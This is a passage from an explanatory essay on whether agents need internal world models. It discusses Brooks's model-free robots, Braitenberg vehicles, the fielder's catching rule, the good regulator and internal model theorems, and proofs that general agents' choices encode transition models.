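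Four people are too few to show how often such a change occurs or why it happened to only half of them. All four met the same dependency while wearing the belt, so exposure alone isn't enough to produce the change. O'Regan and Noë could reply that two of the wearers never fully mastered the dependency, but they would need a way to measure mastery without asking people what they experience. Wächter's description also fits poorly with a theory that tries to do without internal maps, although people's reports of their experience are not good evidence of how their brains work.

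In 2017, Frank Schumann and O'Regan used a different signal, a sound played through headphones that changed with head movements as if it came from a distant source in the north. The sound imitated a dependency people already knew from ordinary hearing, so they didn't have to learn an unfamiliar one. During a short training period, Schumann and O'Regan made the source shift too much or too little whenever the person turned. Afterwards, people misjudged how far they had turned, even with the sound switched off. Schumann and O'Regan take this as evidence that imitating familiar dependencies can quickly produce real changes in perception. Because the changes persisted without the sound, the training must have altered something inside the listeners that estimates how far they turn.

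## Control without a model, and the theorem that every regulator has one

The ants on stilts show that some animals keep track of places they can't sense, but that doesn't mean all spatial behavior depends on such a record. Robots are another way to study this, because a robot's builders know what they put into it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, spent much of the 1980s building mobile robots without a central world model, and he defended the approach in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). A typical mobile robot of the time worked in stages. One program turned camera images into a description of the room, another used the description to plan a route, and a third drove the wheels. The description took a long time to compute and went out of date whenever someone moved a chair, and any mistake in it carried through to the later stages. Brooks's alternative was to sense the world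 continually and so "use the world as its own model", in the words of *Brooks*, a set of notes from the University at Buffalo. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he argued that the design of ordinary computers had strongly influenced researchers' ideas about thinking, and that intelligence in animals is completely different.

### Robots built in layers

One of Brooks's first robots of this kind, Allen, carried a ring of sonar sensors and had three layers of control. The bottom layer kept it from hitting things. About once a second, the sonar measured the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, and the robot stopped if something was straight ahead. Another part of the layer treated each echo as a push away from the surface, stronger for nearer surfaces, and added up the pushes. If the total was large enough, the robot turned and drove in that direction.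 With only this layer running, Allen would sit in an open space until someone approached, then move away.

The middle layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so and combined it with the pushes, so the robot wandered without bumping into things. The top layer looked for a distant open space and steered towards it. All three layers ran at once. A higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower one worked without it, so Brooks could test each layer before adding the next. He called this a subsumption architecture.

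Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, wandered around offices collecting drink cans. Its parts communicated largely through the world. The arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the part that had driven up to the table. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert carried it off as if it had found the can itself.

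These robots coped with cluttered rooms and moving people without a central description of either. But Allen's top layer did keep track of the robot's path, estimating it from the turning of the wheels so that it could correct the heading when obstacles pushed the robot off course. This running total, like the desert ant's, counts as a small world model for the same reasons. Maja Matarić, who also worked in Brooks's laboratory, gave her robot Toto a map so that it could return to places it had visited. The map stored landmarks, such as walls and corridors, and the connections between them, although it was spread over many small behaviours.

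Brooks's claim was narrower than his title suggests. He called representation the wrong unit of abstraction "in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems", which leaves room for it in the other parts. One objection, found in the University at Buffalo notes, is that memory, reasoning and learning from advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. The robots Allen and Herbert did little of any of these, so they aren't evidence against it.

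### A wiring pattern and a running rule

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines that are simpler still. One has two light sensors at the front and a wheel on each side. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, faster in brighter light. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right reads 4. The right wheel turns at speed 6 and the left at speed 4, which turns the vehicle left. It keeps turning until the two readings match, then drives straight at the lamp, speeding up as the light gets brighter. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the same readings turn the vehicle away.

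Mandik's Lego robot had only one light sensor, so it had to remember one reading while it took the next. Braitenberg's vehicle doesn't need that memory because it takes both readings at once. Someone who watched it without seeing the wiring might think it knew where the lamp was and wanted to hit it. Braitenberg warned that people who try to infer a machine's workings from its behaviour tend to overestimate how complicated they are.

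Catching a ball hit high in the air looks harder, because the fielder has to reach the place where the ball will come down. In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman showed how a fielder could get there without predicting the landing point from the ball's speed and direction.

Suppose the ball is coming straight towards her, and ignore air resistance. Let *T* be the ball's total time in the air, *v* its horizontal speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. After *t* seconds, the ball's height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the landing place is *v*(*T* − *t*). If the fielder is standing at the landing place and sees the ball at an angle *α* above the horizontal, then

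tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / [*v*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt*/(2*v*).

The remaining time cancels, so the tangent rises at a steady rate. From anywhere else along the ball's path, it doesn't. Here are the values for a ball with a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second that stays up for four seconds and lands 60 metres away, taking *g* as 10:

| Where the fielder stands | tan *α* after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
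|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m (the ball will pass over her) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 m (the landing place) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 m (the ball will fall short) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

She should run back if the rise is speeding up and forward if it is slowing down. By keeping the rise steady, she arrives where the ball does without knowing its speed, its time in the air or where it will land. In the 1990s, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders and found that their running kept the tangent rising at a nearly constant rate. The fielders were often still running when they met the ball, which would be odd if they had worked out the landing place in advance.

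The rule is a sensorimotor dependency of the kind O'Regan and Noë illustrated with their guided missile, and it replaces a calculation many people would have thought unavoidable. But it only works while the fielder can see the ball. Following the rule also doesn't prove that she has no model. In 2016, Boris Belousov and colleagues simulated a catcher that used a model of the ball's flight to choose its movements. Its best strategy looked just like the simple rules in the literature when it had enough time to watch the ball, but it did better to predict when its reactions were slow compared with the length of the flight.

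The vehicle and the fielder therefore show that some tasks that seem to need a map can be done without one. They don't cover tasks that require information missing from the agent's current sensory signal, such as walking straight back to your keys across a dark hall.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Two decades before Brooks's essay, Conant and Ashby reached a conclusion that seems to rule out his robots. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently.

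The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the response and the state together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The measure of unpredictability is entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more evenly spread.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot, and a caretaker can keep a building comfortable by heating it on cold days, leaving it alone on mild ones and cooling it on hot ones. If he tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to bother with the heating, the building is comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6. The entropy is 0.65 bits. If he always heats on cold days, it falls to zero. (The probabilities come from a worked case in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.)

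The proof generalizes this. If a regulator's responses to the same state sometimes lead to different outcomes, it could instead always give the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. That would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best. The best regulator may still vary at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each state of the system. Its response is then a function of the state, which is all they mean by calling it a model.

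That result is much weaker than the title suggests. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that it "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. A regulator would count as a model of the system if it simply copied the system's state to its output, or if it always did the same thing. If the caretaker's building were so well insulated that it stayed comfortable by itself, the best and simplest policy would be to do nothing in any weather, and doing nothing would count as a "model" of the weather. The theorem also measures success by low entropy, and *A straightforward explanation* points out that a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would meet that standard.

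The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Richard Kennaway, in the comments on *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, objects that an ordinary thermostat lacks this. It senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, but not the weather. Conant and Ashby called regulators that respond to errors "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because they can correct an error only after it has occurred. Their example of a better regulator was a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose brain warms up without cooling first because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. They believed that the theorem covered both kinds. But the proof requires a regulator that can respond separately to each state of the system, and one that senses only the outcome can't in general do this.

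Wentworth gives a version in which the regulator does need something like a model inside it. The regulator has to store information before it is given one of many possible tasks. Similarly, someone who glances round a room before the lights go out, and may then be asked to fetch any one of ten objects, has to remember where all ten are. Wentworth proves that if the range of tasks is wide enough, and the regulator acts optimally while storing as little as possible, then what it stores is equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the states of the system. This is a much more convincing notion of a model, but no animal acts optimally or stores as little as possible.

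### The internal model principle

The internal model principle in control theory, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, is similar to Conant and Ashby's claim but more rigorous. To cancel a class of outside disturbances exactly, and keep doing so when the details of the controlled system change, a controller must contain a part that can generate those disturbances.

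The simplest case is a room that loses heat at a steady two kilowatts. A heater whose output is proportional to the error produces nothing when the error is zero, so the room settles slightly below the target temperature. An integral controller adds up the error over time and sets the heater according to the total. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops changing when the error reaches zero, by which time the heater is supplying exactly two kilowatts. The stored total, which now matches the heat loss, is the controller's internal model. If the heat loss rose and fell in a daily cycle, the controller would need a part that could produce the same cycle.

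Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, note that integral control works in most industrial controllers because modelling a constant disturbance requires no calibration. For more complicated disturbances, the internal model principle requires an exact copy of whatever generates them, which they consider unrealistic. They suggest controlling only discrete events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through the vertical, since many different motions produce the same events. They don't yet have a theory of how this would work.

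The usual one-line version is that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, which *The internal model principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, calls "one of those sentences where every word needs a footnote". *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* describes the principle as a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one general version:

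- The environment affects the controlled system but nothing affects the environment, and the controller can observe the controlled system fully.
- The controller succeeds, so everything eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once there, the controller runs by itself and no longer responds to what it observes.
- Once there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else.

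Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to justify. The third assumption fails for any controller that has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. It would also fail for a thermostat that keeps a room within a temperature range by switching on and off, and for a fielder who has to watch the ball until she catches it. So the principle is a sound result about exact control, but it has little bearing on the cases that made people doubt the need for models. More generally, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that classical results show that an optimal controller can use a predictive internal state, but not that it must.

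### A thermostat with beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that needs none of these assumptions and applies to Braitenberg's vehicles as well as to thermostats. They do this by changing what it means to have a model.

They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. Write *x* for the agent's internal state and *y* for the state of the environment. Each step of time has three parts:

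1. The agent's state determines its action.
2. The action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading.
3. The reading and the agent's state determine the agent's next state.

The pair (*x*, *y*) therefore determines the next pair. An observer chooses a "good set" *G* of pairs that count as success. The set can concern the environment, such as room temperature, or the agent itself, such as its body temperature.

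The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set *R* with three properties. It contains at least one pair, all its pairs belong to *G*, and every pair in it leads to another pair in it. If the agent and the environment start in *R*, they will stay in the good set for ever. (Starting somewhere else may lead to failure.)

The observer can now use *R* to attribute beliefs to the agent:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) in *R*}.

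When the agent is in state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with *x* in *R*.

These beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Suppose a person who knows only that the environment is in one of several states takes an action and gets a reading. She works out what would have happened from each possible state and rules out those that would have given a different reading. She may then forget some of what she knows, which adds possibilities but never removes any. The attributed beliefs are consistent if the agent's new belief always includes every possibility she couldn't rule out.

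A thermostat makes this concrete. Let its internal state be just "on" or "off", let the temperature be a whole number of degrees, and let the good set be every pair with a temperature from 18 to 21. When the heater is on, the room warms by one degree per step, and when it is off, the room cools by one. The thermostat switches off when it reads 21 and on when it reads 18. Starting from 18 degrees with the heater on, the pairs run in a loop:

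(on, 18) → (on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (off, 19) → (on, 18).

These six pairs form the regulating set, so

*ψ*(on) = {18, 19, 20} and *ψ*(off) = {19, 20, 21}.

To check one update, suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 20. The starting belief is that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20. The heater adds one degree, making it 19, 20 or 21, and the reading leaves only 20. The thermostat stays on, so its new belief is again {18, 19, 20}, which includes 20 as required. The person would now know the exact temperature, but the thermostat doesn't store it. If the reading had been 21, the thermostat would have switched off, and *ψ*(off) includes 21.

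To prove this in general, suppose *y* is one of the states in *ψ*(*x*). Then (*x*, *y*) is in *R*, so the next pair (*x*′, *y*′) is also in *R*, and *y*′ must be in *ψ*(*x*′). So the agent's belief always includes every state that the person would still have to consider. The argument also works in reverse, so pairs in *R* lead only to pairs in *R* exactly when the beliefs are consistent. Because *R* lies inside *G*, an agent with these beliefs always believes that it is succeeding. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense.

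The beliefs the observer attributes to the thermostat can also be false. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees with the heater on, the observer can say that the thermostat still believes the temperature is between 18 and 20. But the thermostat contains no record of how much the heater warms the room. The observer supplied that fact when she described the environment and used it to check the update.

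### Doorstops and detectives

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial, and give a doorstop as an example. It has one internal state, one action (staying where it is) and one sensor reading that never changes. If the door stays open, there is a regulating set, and under the theorem the doorstop believes that the door is in one of the states in that set. Because the doorstop has only one state, this belief never changes. The set may be complicated, for instance if the door rattles in the wind, but none of that complexity is in the doorstop.

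At the other extreme, they describe a detective who looks for clues and talks to witnesses until only one culprit is possible. If there are four suspects, her state of mind might at first fit all four, then only the butler and the cook, and finally only the cook. The belief map has to follow these changes because what she does next depends on them. Here the model that the theorem attributes to her reflects what she actually knows.

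The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Its state rules out 21 degrees when the heater is on and 18 when it is off, but doesn't otherwise narrow down the temperature. Braitenberg's vehicle is in between. In Virgo and colleagues' framework, a reading can affect the next action only by changing the agent's state, so the vehicle's state has to include its latest pair of readings. If the vehicle keeps a lamp in front of it, an observer can interpret "left brighter than right" as a belief that the lamp is to the left. This belief isn't trivial, because it changes as the vehicle moves, but it lasts only as long as the readings do.

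Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model. A person can make a doorstop without a theory of doors, and Herbert's hand likewise needed only a beam of light between its fingers.

### What an observer's model settles

According to the Buffalo notes, Brooks wrote that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer". Virgo and colleagues largely agree. They think that a model is part of a stance an observer can choose to take towards a system, but that the patterns that make the stance possible are real.

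The thermostat example shows how much depends on the observer. Suppose she accepts any temperature from 18 to 25 degrees. If the room starts at 25 degrees with the heater off, it cools one degree at a time until the thermostat switches the heater on at 18, so she can add the pairs (off, 22) to (off, 25) to the regulating set. Now *ψ*(off) is {19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25}, so the thermostat's belief has changed although the thermostat and the room are the same as before.

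Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, make a similar argument about computation. They say that whether a physical system computes something depends on how an observer divides it into states, where she draws its boundary and how she interprets the result. They are arguing against the claim that computation is enough for consciousness. Their argument supports a more limited conclusion about spatial perception, namely that an observer's ability to describe an agent as having a model is not evidence that the agent contains one in any sense that Brooks denied.

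So the theorem doesn't settle the dispute between Brooks and his critics. Allen satisfies it and so isn't a counterexample, but a doorstop satisfies it too, so this doesn't show that Allen's bottom layer had a hidden map. Since every regulator has a model in this sense, it is more useful to ask how much the attributed belief depends on the agent's state, and whether that belief stays accurate when the sensors stop supplying information, than to ask whether a regulator has a model.

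The theorem doesn't answer that last question, but the framework can express it. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at 19 while the heater is on, the heater stays on and the room soon passes 21. The woman in the dark hall also gets no new information about her keys as she walks, but she can still keep track of where they are by using her running total. The test of whether an agent can use a state when the thing it stands for is absent distinguishes these two cases, whether or not anyone calls the thermostat's state a belief.

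Virgo and colleagues suggest that researchers might remove the observer's choices by scoring them numerically. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) also takes a numerical approach, but bases it on the lengths of computer programs. The complexity of a record, such as a room's temperature over a week, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Regulation makes the record simpler. If the shortest program is 500 bits long without the regulator and 100 with it, the gap Δ is 400 bits. The regulator contains a model of the world if the world's shortest description is shorter when a description of the regulator is available, and the number of bits saved measures how much of a model it is.

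Ruffini proves that, for any particular combination of a world and a regulator that could have produced the regulated record,

probability ≤ *C* × 2^(*I* − Δ),

where *I* is the number of bits the two share and *C* is a constant. The calculation starts by treating shorter programs as more likely. Each bit by which *I* falls short of the gap halves the limit on the probability, so a large gap counts heavily against any one combination in which the regulator and the world have little in common. It counts less clearly against all of them together, because a great many unlikely combinations can add up to a likely one. The shortest program is also impossible to compute in general, so anyone who applied the result would have to rely on estimates.

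The theorem concerns what to infer from the record, not what a successful regulator must contain. Someone who stops a noisy machine by pressing its off switch turns a complicated record into a very simple one, but she may know nothing about the machine except where the switch is. Ruffini's result makes this combination of a simple record and so little knowledge improbable in advance, but once we know that she pressed the switch, it gives us no reason to think she has a model of the machine.

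The off switch, the doorstop and the thermostat each have a single fixed goal, which is part of why they can work with such simple mechanisms. An agent that has to pursue many different goals in the same surroundings can't rely on an arrangement that happens to suit one of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a theorem that if an agent is sufficiently general and capable, one can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices.

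## What an agent with many goals must know about its world

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove the theorem that Cifuentes extends. They show that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its surroundings behave, and that one can reconstruct a transition model from its choices. They present this as an answer to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. That claim might lead engineers to hope that a robot could handle almost any task without learning how its surroundings behave, which is usually the hard part.

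### Goals, depth and failure

The world in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. At each step the agent takes one of at least two actions, and the probability *P* of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action immediately, on the next step or at any later time. Longer goals combine these in sequence, as in "go to the kitchen, then pick up the cup, then return to the hall". The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in the sequence, three in this case. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

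The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate *δ* limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time, and it must meet the same standard for every goal up to depth *n*. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate *P̂* with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

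For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when *n* = 51 and 0.033 when *n* = 501. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. Even for an agent with *δ* = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* = 501.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. Suppose an action leads to some state one time in a thousand. With *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 501, the error could be 0.002, twice the probability, so the agent may not need to know that the event can happen.

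### Where the agent's preference flips

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Imagine a wheeled robot that gets over a door sill 70% of the time. We give it a goal with two alternatives. It can start by flashing a green light, in which case it must then try the sill ten times and get over at most *k* times. Or it can start by flashing a red light, and then it must get over more than *k* times in ten. It can't cheat by failing on purpose, because an attempt means taking the same action each time. These are its chances if it carries out its choice as well as possible:

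| *k* | Green: at most *k* successes | Red: more than *k* successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot flashes red when *k* is 6 or less and green when it is 7 or more. An observer who sees the switch at 7 estimates the probability as 7/10. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because a perfect robot would switch at the same *k* for any probability from about 0.65 to 0.74. More attempts narrow that range. The observer needs to see only the first flash in each case, not the robot trying the sill.

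An imperfect robot can pick the worse alternative only when its chance is close enough to the better one's. With *δ* = 0.1, that means at least 90% as high. No row in the table comes near that, so the robot still has to flip at 7. With *δ* = 0.5, it might flip anywhere from 6 to 8.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for trying the sill and one for the result, and the flash adds one more to the total. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21, and 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. To reconstruct the whole transition model, the observer repeats the questions for every combination of state, action and next state.

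Few robots need to achieve a goal such as getting over a sill at most six times in ten. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find this class of goals unnatural and note that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The objection is fair, since these goals come close to testing knowledge of *P* directly.

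Cifuentes partly meets it by showing that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal gives the agent a choice between just two sequences, such as failing once or succeeding several times in a row. The robot has a 0.30 chance of failing on one attempt, a 0.34 chance of three successes in a row and a 0.24 chance of four. If it is perfect, it will choose three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes. From those two choices alone, we can infer that *P*, its chance of success on one attempt, is between 0.68 and 0.72.

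### Reading a model from choices

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

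With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least training and 0.066 for those with the most. At depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. An error of 0.031 is probably close to the lowest achievable. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. So the procedure seems to have recovered nearly everything those agents had learned.

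It worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless for them. Their low average failure rate was enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* later gave a proof that covers this case, with an error bound that depends on average performance instead of performance on the worst goal.

But each agent had learned an explicit transition model and planned with it, although the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore confirms that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

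### How much of the world an agent has to know

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no transition model if all its goals concern the next step. To be optimal, it needs only a list of the best action for each state and target. If every action from a given state has the same effect, every choice is equally good, so any list is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the list therefore can't rule out any value of *P*.

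An agent may also have a single long-term goal, like many of the machines that people cite against world models. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much information such an agent's choices give about its world. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign one action to each state. If all possible worlds are initially equally likely, each assignment is best in an equal share of them. Learning which assignment is best therefore gives log₂(5²⁰), or about 46 bits, of information. A full transition model of the same world contains 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues add that their result does not show what form an internal model would take.

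Even an agent with many goals may need only part of a model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) use Gibson's concept of affordances, the actions a situation makes possible for a particular agent. For example, a robot gripper can lift a block that has nothing on top of it, whatever its task, but it can't lift one from under a stack. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent at long tasks made up of actions it can use, its choices determine an accurate transition model for those actions. The theorem doesn't require the agent to know anything about other actions.

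They also tested partial models in a simulation where a robot had to move three blocks close together, with a large language model predicting the results of its actions. Planning with only usable actions found a rewarding arrangement after an average of 2.75 simulated searches, while planning with all actions found none in four, the maximum allowed. The test had only four runs of each method, but it illustrates why a model limited to what an agent can do might be more useful than a complete one.

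An agent can also know what its actions lead to without knowing what causes what. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The 2025 theorem concerns an agent whose goals vary while its environment stays the same, and such an agent needs less knowledge. Suppose pressing a switch lights both a lamp and the wall beside it. A robot can plan perfectly with a model that predicts both results, without knowing whether the lamp lights the wall or the wall lights the lamp. The difference matters only when someone changes the arrangement, for example by painting the wall black.

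### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes removes two of the original theorem's assumptions. One is that the agent never acts at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between green and red, then carries out its choice as well as possible. It succeeds half the time whatever *k* is, because the two alternatives' chances of success add up to one. No agent can do better than succeeding every time, so the robot's failure rate is at most 0.5, yet we can learn nothing about the sill from its choices.

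Below 0.5, though, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the two differ enough, so the observer can again look for a flip, but the estimate is less precise. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for an agent that never acts at random.

The other assumption is that the agent always sees which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the new bound holds without this assumption, even when the agent has no useful sensors at all. After the flash, a robot without sensors does as well by moving at random as by any other method. It will eventually try the sill ten times, and a referee who can see the robot counts how often it gets over. The robot needs knowledge only at the flash, because it has to choose the likelier alternative.

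The robot's competence is odd because it can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, and it could never have learned *P* from its own experience. Cifuentes also notes that moving at random is good enough only because the goals have no time limit, and that the result might be false if they had one.

The most important caveat is that the goals must refer to real states of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Suppose the robot's input is the same wherever it goes. Then no movement is better than any other at producing a particular input, so the robot's choices can be optimal whether it gets over the sill 10% or 90% of the time. An observer can't use those choices to find out which rate is correct. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

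### Goals about sensory input

A naive agent has no access to the state of its environment, so it can't aim to put its sensor two centimetres to the left of a lamp. It can only aim for a certain input, such as the one it had before the lamp moved. Poincaré's compensations are goals of this kind. If two worlds gave the same inputs in response to the same movements, the agent could make the same choices in both and do equally well, even if the worlds differed in other ways.

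Animals arguably do have goals about real states. An ant has to get home to survive, and merely sensing that it is home won't keep it alive, so natural selection depends on where the ant actually is. But the theorem requires an agent that responds well to a great many different goals, and selection gives an ant only a few.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* considers an agent that has only its observations. It replaces goals about states with bets on future observations. For each bet, the agent is given a series of actions and, before carrying them out, must answer yes or no to whether a certain observation will follow. If the agent rarely gives the wrong answer when one answer is clearly better, its memory must distinguish histories that require opposite answers.

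The two women in the dark hall have the same input but left their keys in different places. Suppose each bets on whether she will touch her keys if she walks five metres roughly south-west, and the chance is 0.9 for the first woman and 0.1 for the second. If they had the same memories, they would have to bet alike. If both say yes, the first does as well as possible, but the second wins with probability 0.1 when she could have had 0.9. Their average failure rate, measured in the same way as *δ*, is 0.44. It is also 0.44 if both say no or both toss a coin, so they can do better only if their memories differ.

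Yes-or-no answers show only whether the chance is above one half. To estimate the chance itself, an observer can have the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat this with different lotteries. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

An agent that bets well on its future observations is almost by definition good at predicting them, so the theorem's conclusion about prediction is less surprising than it may sound. The conclusion about memory is more useful, because it applies whenever the present input leaves out something the agent needs. Both conclusions depend on which bets the agent faces, so the woman doesn't have to remember the colour of the shelf if no bet's outcome depends on it.

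The bets require an agent to know how its input will change as it acts, which is close to what O'Regan and Noë say a perceiver must know. So for an agent limited to sensory input, the strongest of these theorems requires knowledge of sensorimotor dependencies, at least for the cases tested. It leaves open whether that knowledge describes anything beyond the agent's own input, so it doesn't favour world models over sensorimotor dependencies.

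### Information in a policy and a model in use

A policy is the complete rule that specifies an agent's action for each goal and each history. Richens and colleagues prove that a good enough policy determines the transition probabilities. They conclude that the agent must have learned a world model, but say they have shown only that the model is "encoded in the agent's policy", not that the agent uses it to plan or for anything else. The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" is closer than "need" to what they proved.

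An agent whose policy determines the probabilities does not necessarily represent them. An engineer who knows the sill could control a robot with a table that lists the right first flash for each goal. The robot's preference would flip at 7, so an observer could estimate *P* from its choices as well as from any other robot's. But no single part of the table stands for *P*. To get the number, the observer has to compare several entries, apply the formula for repeated attempts, and already know that the robot performs well, since a badly made table might flip at 7 by accident.

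The table passes the basic tests for an internal representation. It guides what the robot does, the robot can use it far from the sill, and its entries can be wrong. Lee and Millar's stricter standard, whether the agent can correct the state after a failure, is more revealing. Suppose the sill becomes harder to cross, and the robot now gets over it only half the time. The table robot has to correct its entries one by one. A robot that calculates its choices from a single stored number for the sill has to change only that number, and all its choices will then change to match, including those for goals it has never tried.

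Researchers could use this difference as a test by changing one thing in the world, letting the agent discover the change while pursuing one goal, and checking whether its choices for other goals change too. The theorem doesn't predict the result, because it applies only to an agent that already does well at all its goals.

An obvious objection is that no real agent could hold such a table. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that one can imagine an infinite look-up table that behaves exactly like an agent, but argues that limited memory rules it out in practice. The number of possible sub-goals supports this argument, even in a small world. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action combinations, so a single sub-goal could refer to any of 2¹⁰⁰ sets of them, or about 10³⁰.

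However, the proof needs only a tiny fraction of these goals. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, and at depth 51, about 25 questions are enough for each. A table with 50,000 entries would fit easily on a cheap chip. The fewer goals the proof needs, the easier it is for an agent without a compact model to satisfy the proof's conditions. The case for a compact internal model therefore depends on the great variety of goals together with limited memory, not on the theorem alone.

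The theorem also can't account for an agent whose model is badly wrong, because the proof assumes that the agent succeeds, so the model it yields must be close to the truth. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant that assumes the agent's choices are good according to its own model, rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This is closer to what philosophers mean by a representation, but the variant assumes from the start that the agent has one.

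Someone who holds the skill reading could accept all of these theorems, because a broad enough ability would determine how the agent answers each of the observer's questions. The agent also never has to give all the answers at once. While the table robot pursues one goal, it uses only one of its 50,000 entries.

The theorem is a bigger problem for Brooks's position than for the sensorimotor theorists'. It shows that an agent cannot become good at nearly everything without acquiring, in some form, detailed information about what its actions lead to. General competence in a world is at least as hard to learn as the world's behaviour. But Brooks's own robots had a few fixed goals, so the theorem does not apply to them. His advice to use the world as its own model also still holds for the layout of the present scene, because the agent in the original theorem sees the whole state at every step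 and never needs a record of where anything is.

Neural networks fall in between, since nobody fills in their entries by hand or gives them a number for the sill. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's choices depend on its internal activity, so any information in the choices must also be present in that activity. This doesn't settle whether the network holds the information as one reusable model or as thousands of separate habits, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

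## Maps found inside networks that were not given one

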